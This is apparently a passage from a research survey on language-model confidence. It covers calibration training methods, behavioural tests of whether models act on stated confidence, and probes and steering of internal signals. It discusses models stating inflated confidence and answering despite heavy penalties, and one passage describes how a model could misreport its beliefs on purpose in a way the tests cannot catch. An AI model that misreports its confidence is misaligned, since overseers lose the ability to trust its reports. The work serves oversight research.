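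### Confidence without a written number

A model that writes its confidence as text must pick one number, and it tends to pick from a short list. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with a differentiable readout, which the paper calls CREDO. Two spare tokens, H and L, stand for high and low. When the model reaches the confidence slot, a program reads the probability it gives to each and computes

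$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}.$$

If H has a probability of 3% and L has 1%, the confidence $c$ is 75%. Because $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can directly compute how to change the weights to reduce the squared error. When the model writes its confidence as a number instead, training has to sample a number, score it and adjust the probability of writing it again.

The paper also tested how much the written number leaves out. For the other methods, it averaged all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, without retraining. This improved discrimination every time. For correctness-only training in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Part of what looks like ignorance in a written confidence therefore comes from having to choose a single number.

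CREDO lets the confidence signal influence what the model learns about answering. During training, it gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the confidence readout, such as an error at 90% confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.3% to 72.1%. But nothing in the method makes the finished model use the readout when it acts. The paper's fully decoupled reference design, which has a separate output layer, also removes the influence during training.

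Ni and colleagues make the same separation with CoCal (companion confidence calibration). While a model trains on correctness, they save its internal states for each response and whether the response was right. They then train a small separate network, the companion, to predict correctness from those states. Training the companion takes about 15 seconds and doesn't affect the model.

After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B got 60% of its answers right when it also had to state its confidence, which averaged 97%. The companion's average confidence was 64%, almost exactly the model's success rate of 63.8% when it only had to answer. The companion also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.72 for the stated confidence. On factual questions, which were not in its training data, the companion's calibration error was about 0.10, compared with 0.35 for RLCR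 and 0.48 for DCPO.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that CoCal doesn't correct the model's spoken confidence. An overseer would have two very different numbers for the same answer. The companion's number predicts success better, but it needn't be closer to the belief the model acts on. A model that answers every question, however heavily errors are penalized, might be acting on a belief much closer to the spoken 97%.

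### Behavioral calibration

Wu and colleagues arrived at the RLCR reward by averaging over penalties for wrong answers, and used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model's accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for correctness-only training. The calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. The AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90, which was higher than for any of the much larger commercial models in their comparison.

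Wu and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and it answered only 5.8% correctly. The earlier training had raised its AUROC on these questions from 0.56 to 0.70 and lowered its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects. The ability to rank answers partly carried over, but the model was still far too confident. Its Brier score was 0.34, while stating 5.8% confidence every time would have earned a better score of 0.05.

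In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of its solution, and the reward depended only on the product of these numbers. The model could therefore score well even when its confidence in individual steps was misleading. If it gives 80% to each of ten steps in a wrong solution, the product is 11%, which is a sensible confidence for the whole solution, but the confidence in the individual steps is still too high. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in their trained model. Basing the reward on the lowest number instead of the product improved the confidence for individual steps but made it slightly worse for the whole solution.

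The training algorithm also produces a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. On BeyondAIME, the critic of a model rewarded only for correctness had a surprisingly low calibration error of 0.06, while the model's own stated confidence had an error of 0.56. The critic lost this advantage on SimpleQA, where its error was 0.67.

### The habits a model starts with

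Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, and this limits confidence reports as much as it limits hedging. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, and the numbers clustered on the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

They show why such a habit is hard to break. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. The pressure on value $i$ is

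$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing that value, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the model's average reward. However good a value is, training hardly promotes it if the model hardly ever writes it. Take a question on which the true chance is 30%, and a model that writes 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The pressure toward 30% is then about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model wrote the two values equally often. If training samples eight responses at a time, about 92% of the batches for this question won't contain the better value at all.

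When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it still used few distinct confidence values. Its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard benchmark, MinervaMath, than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower. They conclude that training mostly moved probability between a few dominant numbers and didn't teach the model to tell right answers from wrong. That seems too strong, since RLCR raised the AUROC from 72 to 82 out of 100 in their own averages for mathematics benchmarks. But the model does use few values, so its calibration error can fall largely because it replaces one habitual number with another.

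Their remedy, CalibSFT, changes the habit before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence, which is the average of its own outcome and the share of the 50 that are correct. They then select equal numbers of examples at each confidence value. The model imitates the confidence in all of these examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones, so that it learns to express doubt without learning the mistakes in the incorrect responses.

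This helped all five confidence-training methods tested. In mathematics, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points, and its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. DCPO also improved, most of all on MinervaMath, where its calibration error fell from 29 points to 9. Evidently, the model's initial tendencies still affect its confidence reports even when confidence has its own reward. Without the reinforcement learning, CalibSFT made the confidence numbers more accurate on average but worse at ranking answers in unfamiliar subjects, where AUROC fell from 66 to 61.

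### Decisions made for the model

All of these studies check the trained number against whether the answer was right, and in several, a program outside the model also uses the number to make decisions. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and took a vote weighted by stated confidence, which did better than a simple majority vote. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* kept only the half of the mathematics answers with the highest readouts, and 98.6% of those were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR. Wang and colleagues report benefits from using confidence to choose which answers to withhold and which model should handle a question.

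The same is true of the abstentions in Wu and colleagues' main results. Their charts show more abstentions as the user's tolerance for error falls, but the model has answered every question, and the fixed rule turns some of those answers into abstentions.

No experiment above took a model that had learned to state its confidence, let it make a later choice itself, such as whether to answer under a penalty, and checked whether its stated confidence predicted that choice. This is the main gap in the training evidence. The closest result is Wu and colleagues' preliminary attempt to train the choice directly, in which the refusal rate hardly changed with the penalty in the prompt. That model hadn't learned to report a number, so the result can't show a report diverging from an action. It does show that rewarding sensible abstention may fail to produce it, even when the same kind of model can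 learn to write a confidence number that a simple rule could use to abstain well. He and colleagues did train a model to abstain according to a target in the prompt, so this failure isn't inevitable.

The models that Tan and colleagues trained on Big-Math could be used for the missing test. They answer about equally well but state different levels of confidence, depending on which mistakes the reward penalized more. A tester could give them all the same questions, with the same penalties for errors and the option to abstain. If a model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain depend on the same estimate, the models that state lower confidence should abstain more often.

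## Behavioural tests: do models act on the confidence they state

Several groups have given finished models a choice that should depend on how likely the model thinks something is, then compared that choice with the model's stated confidence. Such a test measures a mismatch at one moment. Finding out whether confidence training caused or widened it would require testing the same model before and after that training, which none of these studies did.

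### Answering when errors cost more

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval, in which the prompt states how many points the model loses for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and the model has to work out how confident it should be before answering. If the penalty is $\lambda$ points, a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and abstaining when it is below. This threshold is 9% at the lowest penalty, 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at the highest. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

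The ten models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At a penalty of 10, that confidence implies an expected score of $0.67 - 3.30 = -2.63$ per answer.

Wang and colleagues checked how often each model made the choice that its own stated confidence recommended. They also calculated what each model would have scored if an outside program, or scaffold, had applied the threshold to the stated number and made the choice instead. They divided the scores by $1+\lambda$ so that the largest penalties don't dominate. The table covers penalties of 10 and above, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

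| Model and questions | Calibration error | Choices that fit stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, stated confidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.09 | 16% | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 0.07 | 16% | −0.11 | 0.00 |
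| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 0.07 | 42% | −0.06 | 0.01 |

The higher scores in the last column are weak evidence that the stated confidence is informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's confidence is badly calibrated, and even with the scaffold it scores lower than it would by declining every question. The scaffold seems to help mainly by withholding answers. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated only about 81% confidence although nearly all its answers were right. Using that confidence to decide whether to answer lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

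*BAS* generalises a similar calculation into the Behavioral Alignment Score, which adds up the payoff from answering or abstaining over a range of risk thresholds. The score measures how well a model's confidence would support these decisions. A model can score well and still not act on its confidence when it chooses for itself whether to answer.

Poor calibration doesn't explain the mismatch between stated confidence and choices in RiskEval. GPT-5-mini is fairly well calibrated on GPQA Diamond, yet its choices there fit its confidence even less often. The match rate can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that answers every question will match its stated confidence whenever that confidence is high enough to justify answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best match rate on Humanity's Last Exam, 62%, but its calibration error was 0.73.

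RiskEval uses stated confidence as a stand-in for belief, so a model that answers despite a high penalty might be acting on a higher estimate than the one it states. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. To justify answering at a penalty of 100, a model would have to be more than 99% sure of nearly every answer to some of the hardest questions available. It seems more likely that the penalty had little effect on the choice. If so, RiskEval mostly found models whose decision to answer doesn't depend on any estimate of being right, which is a different fault from acting on a hidden estimate.

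The prompt may have contributed, since it includes a request for the model's "best answer" and mentions abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, got nearly the opposite result. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs, each paying 1 dollar for success and costing 1 dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. In a single reply, the model wrote its chance of success and then "YES" or "NO" to the contract. When they grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far, a cutoff on stated confidence correctly predicted nearly all of them. This held for every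 model they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mostly acted in line with their stated confidence, but they still chose badly because they were overconfident.

This setup makes it easier for a model's decisions to match its stated confidence, because the prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and the confidence number was already in the text when the model wrote its decision. In RiskEval, the prompt asks for the answer first and the confidence second, so the number may come too late to affect the choice. It may even reflect the model's commitment to an answer it has already given. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues for a similar interpretation, using a two-stage test in which models can abstain.

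Barkan and colleagues also fitted the cutoffs to the models' decisions instead of deriving them from the payoffs. Someone indifferent to risk would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success, but the models' cutoffs were generally higher. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of them, although its average stated confidence had fallen much less and was still above 50%. They interpret this as risk aversion, but it could also be a small drift within one conversation, in which failures lowered the belief behind the model's choices more than the confidence it stated. As Tsakas showed for people, choices like these can't distinguish a change in belief from a preference.

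### Bets and games

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for the probability of each event, then, in a separate conversation, showed it a market price and asked it to bet up to a fixed sum in line with its beliefs.

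A model that believes an event has probability $p$ should bet on it if $p$ is above the market price $m$, and against it if $p$ is below. A bettor who cares only about average winnings should stake everything. One who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth should stake a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of their money when betting on the event, which is half if $p$ is 70% and $m$ is 40%.

The models bet on the side their stated confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. In economists' two-option games, people act in line with their own forecasts about 75% to 89% of the time. Assuming logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been. Each model's bets under the two payoff rules correlated at around 90%, so the models evidently followed some consistent policy that their stated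 probabilities didn't capture.

That policy need not reflect a different belief. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should bet against it when the price is 85%, but it might instead bet on the event because it expects it to happen. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so perfectly. However, neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check can't detect that error. The market price is also evidence about the event, so a model might revise its belief after seeing the price, despite the instruction.

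In another experiment, Pal and colleagues let models use a search tool on trivia questions if they were unsure of the answer. They checked whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, without assuming a particular cutoff. The relationship was usually positive but only moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was about zero. In a third experiment, a user challenged the model's answer, and the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities or repeated sampling. Models generally defended an answer more often when they were more confident in it, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so most reliably.

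Across these experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency. This estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models, but it does not support the idea that good calibration ensures that a model acts on its confidence. Pal and colleagues also compare ways of measuring confidence. Stated confidence was about as well calibrated as confidence from repeated sampling (calibration error of 0.13 against 0.12) but much less consistent (0.36 against 0.61). This comparison is unfair to stated confidence, because the betting and search experiments used stated confidence, while sampling was used only for the user challenges.

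*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a similar gap in repeated games with two actions, A and B. The model sees the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, and the opponent chooses A or B with fixed probabilities. The paper measured the model's belief about those probabilities both by asking the model and by decoding its internal states, then calculated what the best response to each belief would earn. For three open models, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, and the same pattern held for the stated belief. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play.

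Part of the reason is that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A more than a 90% probability when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was best. After the experimenters swapped the labels, the models still preferred A. A tester who inferred beliefs from these choices would conclude that the model had misjudged its opponent, even though the choice partly reflected the labels.

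Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. The standard prompt asked for only a letter, so the models couldn't reason in writing before choosing. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in two-action games but reopened in three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in the base versions of their open models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of the gap, though this comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence training.

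### What an action reveals beyond the report

Tests based on bets and best responses can reveal a mismatch between stated confidence and actions only if the tester knows what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin and colleagues avoid this requirement by testing whether any stable preferences could explain the reports and actions together. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability $p$ that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, each model chose an action $a$: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The true state $\theta$ is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not.

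Their sufficiency test checks for the property called decision-sufficiency, which they write as

$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Among patients with the same reported probability, the model's action should be unrelated to who is ill. Suppose a model reports 40% for a large group of patients but diagnoses the condition in only half of them. If 60% of the diagnosed half are ill and 20% of the other half are, the model has distinguished between patients to whom it gave the same number, using information that its report left out.

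The monotonicity test checks that actions shift in a consistent direction as the report rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$ when it reports $p$. Let $d_a$ be how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. For any two reports $p < p'$, the test requires

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\leq\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

So a higher reported risk should move the model toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nobody knows the values $d_a$, so Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into five groups by size and check whether any values make the inequality hold across the groups. A model fails only if no such values exist. Both tests are needed because a model that acted at random would pass the sufficiency test even though its reports had no influence on its actions.

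Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The patients came from four datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the sufficiency test. On the monotonicity test, nine showed a clear shift in the right direction, six were compatible with a flat response somewhere along the range, and one, Llama on fever, moved in the wrong direction.

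Recalibrating the reports against the true outcomes didn't repair the sufficiency failures, because recalibration can relabel every 40% as 35% but can't separate patients who were given the same number. Confidence training that only moves the numbers toward the right average therefore doesn't fix this kind of mismatch.

To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true state from the report alone, then from both the report and the action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 at high effort, 5.1% for DeepSeek, 6.2% for GPT-5 at minimal effort and 15.2% for Llama. In the example of patients reported at 40% whose true rates are 20% and 60%, the reduction would be 17%. A 5% reduction would correspond to true rates of about 29% and 51%. The strongest models' failures are small on average, but they could still matter for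 a patient near the threshold for treatment.

A model could pass both tests and still misreport on purpose. As Yamin and colleagues show, passing means only that, on the cases tested, the model behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the reports. Suppose a model's internal estimate is 90% for some patients and 40% for others, but it reports 40% for both groups and treats both as someone with a 40% belief would. The tests can't catch this, because they detect actions that reveal information missing from the reports, and this model's actions reveal nothing extra about who is ill. If it later acted on the 90% estimate outside the test, the earlier results would have given no warning.

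Failing the sufficiency test doesn't prove misreporting either, because the kind of noise Wolff and Folli found in people is enough to cause a failure. If a model reports 40% in one conversation and acts on an estimate of 50% in another, an observer will learn something from the action that wasn't in the report, even though the same process produced both estimates.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

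Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each of a model's answers as a noisy reading of one underlying degree of belief. (Wilder also worked on the study by Yamin and colleagues.) They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and predicting the result of a social science experiment. For each case they asked for 16 separate outputs. Three were judgments of probability, such as a number or a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

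Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has a single latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The reported number varies randomly around $z$. For each decision prompt $j$, the chance of saying yes rises with $z$:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply it switches from no to yes. The variable $z$ has to carry all the information the 16 outputs share about a case. If the model's answers to different prompts were unconnected, no value of $z$ could predict them.

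To test this, they inferred $z$ for new cases from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two latent quantities instead of one did not improve the predictions.

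The stated number was a good measure of the latent belief. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance accuracy achieved with all the other outputs. Together with the results of Yamin and colleagues, this suggests that a capable model reports a slightly imprecise version of the same estimate it uses to make decisions.

A model could understate all its beliefs and still have high ranking accuracy if it kept them in the same order, because each prompt has its own $\alpha_j$ that can absorb the shift. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared the probability at which models switched decisions with the cutoff their instructions implied. They described the same decision in three ways. In one prompt, they told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, they said that missing a case was nine times as bad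 as a needless screening. In the third, they offered a bet that gained 9 points or lost 1. All three imply a cutoff of 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cutoffs they present, switched close to the instructed cutoffs. Weaker models had different cutoffs for different descriptions and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet.

This is the best behavioral evidence against a large mismatch in capable models, because it compares the choice with the size of the reported probability, not just its rank. But the cutoffs were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, so the experiment didn't test what these models do when they should act only if nearly certain. Some prompts also state the cutoff, so the model only has to compare its estimate with a number in the text. And like the tests of Yamin and colleagues, the method can't detect a belief that affects none of the 16 answers.

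### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Newest or strongest models | How the tester asked for confidence and choice | What the prompt said about stakes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | One reply, answer first | Penalty, but no cutoff | Poor at high penalties |
| Barkan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One reply, number first | Payoffs, and advice to decline if unsure | Close, with fitted cutoffs |
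| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | Payoffs for bets; advice to search if unsure | Poor for bets, moderate for searches |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5.4 mini | Separately, with only a letter for the choice | Payoffs | Poor, better in GPT-5.4 mini |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | Separately | Implied by the medical setting | Imperfect, but close in the strongest models |
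| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | Separately, with reasoning before each answer | Usually a cutoff, costs or payoffs | Close in the strongest models |

Model strength explains part of the pattern. Agreement improves with capability in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, and the weakest model did worst in those of Yamin and colleagues. But Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Most of the poor results come from models older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra, and none of these studies tested the strongest models under RiskEval's heavy penalties.

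There is direct evidence that asking for the confidence and the choice in one conversation helps. When Pal and colleagues had models end their initial answer with a confidence percentage, the models became more consistent about which answers they defended. Consistency rose by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when confidence was estimated from sampling, but by only 0.01 when it was estimated from token probabilities.

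Smolin and Wilder found one reason why separate conversations lower agreement. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities reported for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations about the same patient may therefore involve somewhat different beliefs, and a tester who compares a report from one with an action from the other will count that difference as a mismatch. Predictions generally improved when they used outputs that followed the same reasoning. But a shared conversation can't be the deciding factor, because RiskEval found poor agreement within one reply and Smolin and Wilder found close agreement across 16 separate prompts.

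The type of action probably matters more. In RiskEval, acting on low confidence means declining to answer, and standard training on right and wrong answers doesn't reward declining. Deciding whether to recommend a screening or vote to eliminate a player involves no comparable default, since either choice is an ordinary answer. A strong habit of answering would produce RiskEval's flat response even in a model that acts sensibly on the same confidence in other tasks.

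Clear instructions about the stakes also seem to help models act on their stated confidence, but they change what the test measures. If a prompt says "screen if the probability is at least 10%", a match between stated confidence and action shows that the model can apply a given rule to its estimate. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases the stakes are only implied, so a match would show that the model acts on its estimate without being given a rule. An AI agent deciding whether to halt and ask for help will often have to infer the stakes too, and the evidence for agreement is weaker in such cases.

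These differences suggest a more decisive experiment. A tester could give one capable model decisions with confidence cutoffs from 5% to 99%, some about whether to abstain and others about which of two actions to recommend. If the model's choices followed its stated confidence except when that meant declining a question, the mismatch would come from a habit of answering. If its choices stopped following its stated confidence above some level in both kinds of decision, the stated number would be a poor guide above that level to the belief it acts on.

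### How often current models guess

The newest models have had little testing of this kind, but some tests measure how often models answer when they don't know. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In a 2026 ranking by the firm, the lowest rates were 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but neither was among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

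These rates measure only how models act. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it might get wrong, however little it knows, which may be how a model as small as MiniCPM5-1B came first. A high rate also doesn't show that a model ignores its confidence. One model might guess more often than another because it is surer of its wrong answers, or because it answers at levels of confidence where the other would decline. Asking both models for their confidence on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. If both stated 30% on the same question and only one answered, they would be applying different cutoffs to the same number, or acting on beliefs that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

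## Measurements inside models: which internal signal the report reads

Behavioral tests can show that a model's reports and choices disagree, but not why. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the estimate behind those reports and choices and check what depends on it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. A probe is a simple formula that reads a quantity from these numbers. To make a probe for abstention, researchers record the activations $h$ on many questions, note whether the model abstained on each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

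$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to what happened. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about the choice. The model may still not use that information.

Activation steering tests whether it does. Researchers average the activations over cases of high confidence, subtract the average over cases of low confidence, and get a direction $v$. They then add some amount of it while the model works on a new question,

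$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and see what changes. If the model abstains less, something along that direction influences abstention. It need not be confidence alone, since high-confidence cases may differ from low-confidence ones in other ways.

### Steering confidence shifts abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues used both methods to test whether models rely on their confidence when they decide to abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In phase 1, the models had to pick an answer. The researchers calculated each model's token confidence by taking the probability it gave to its chosen option and rescaling it, using separate questions, to match the model's accuracy. To get its stated confidence, they asked the model in a separate query to place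 its answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In phase 2, the models got the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and the accuracy of its remaining answers was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. Its token confidence, measured in phase 1 before it could abstain, predicted these choices. Ten points more confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. But a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 reached only 0.11, so much of the variation in abstention remains unexplained.

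The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. The models they kept abstain fairly readily, so the results may not apply to models that answer almost everything, as Wang and colleagues' models did under heavy penalties.

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 by adding a confidence direction to its activations on 500 new questions. They built the direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all answered correctly, and the added vector was never more than 6% of the size of the activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy among answered questions fell from 59% with low-confidence steering to 54% with high-confidence steering, so the extra answers were somewhat worse.

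The researchers then attributed 67% of the steering effect to redistributed confidence, meaning a shift in probability from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule by which Gemma turns a given confidence into a choice. The 67% is less informative than it looks, because the measure of redistributed confidence is very nearly a measure of the choice itself. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the best answer, and the researchers measured redistributed confidence by the change in the margin between those two probabilities. They also chose the high- and low-confidence cases by this margin, so the steering direction may partly represent an inclination to abstain instead of a belief about the answer. The steering result shows that an internal signal governs abstention, but not how far that signal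 is a belief.

In phase 4, the prompt told each model to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and token confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions the models would abstain on. DeepSeek came close to following the instruction: at 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 76%. At the same confidence, GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of only 46%, so it was far more cautious than instructed. Gemma barely abstained under the original prompt, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

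In these experiments, stated confidence was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. Yet it improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence and question properties. For GPT-4o, the measure of fit for phase 2 rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

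To find out where the two kinds of confidence come from, Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's activations just before it gave its answer. The activations accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. Given the activations, neither kind of confidence helped predict the other. They conclude that both are partial readouts of one richer internal state. That state also predicted abstention better than the two measures combined. The additional information didn't seem to be about whether the answer was correct, because the information a correctness probe added to the two measures predicted abstention no better than chance.

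### Readiness to commit

If stated confidence predicts correctness poorly but helps predict abstention, it may measure how ready the model is to commit to its answer. Kumaran tested this in two stages in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate query, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, the model sees its answer again, but not its rating. It then either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

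Kumaran measured how much better each kind of confidence predicts the choice than the truth:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Four models answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap was 0.13 for ratings in classes and 0.20 for ratings from 0 to 100, but only 0.02 for token confidence. The class ratings of four reasoning models had a similar median gap, 0.16, across four sets of questions. The standard prompt warned the models to be careful. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set from 72% to 35%, but ratings still predicted the choice better than they predicted the truth.

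A positive gap isn't enough to show that ratings follow something other than the truth. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence in half its answers and 80% in the rest, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many of the answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.38, although this model reports honestly and acts on its reports.

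To address this problem, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that token confidence could account for. In the eight combinations, what was left of the class ratings still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the main text and 0.67 in the supplement, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that the ratings couldn't account for still predicted correctness, at 0.69. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment readiness, the model's disposition to stand behind its answer, and is not an estimate of correctness.

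A mistaken belief would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has one noisy estimate of its chance of being right and uses it for both the rating and the choice. The errors in that estimate will predict what the model does but not whether its answer is correct. The analysis makes it unlikely that ratings contain much information about correctness beyond token confidence, but it can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from an error that the report and the action share.

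Under both interpretations, stated confidence follows the model's behavior, which matters more for drift than whether that confidence is accurate. If an acting belief is often wrong, a faithful report of it should predict the model's choices better than it predicts the facts. Kumaran's result makes stated confidence less useful to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right, but for an overseer who wants to know what the model will do, it is evidence that reports and acting beliefs are linked before any confidence training.

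### A shared state

*Reported Confidence* also searches for this link inside Gemma 4 31B, guided by earlier experiments. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The researchers traced this route partly by blocking information flow between positions. The stored result explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities didn't explain.

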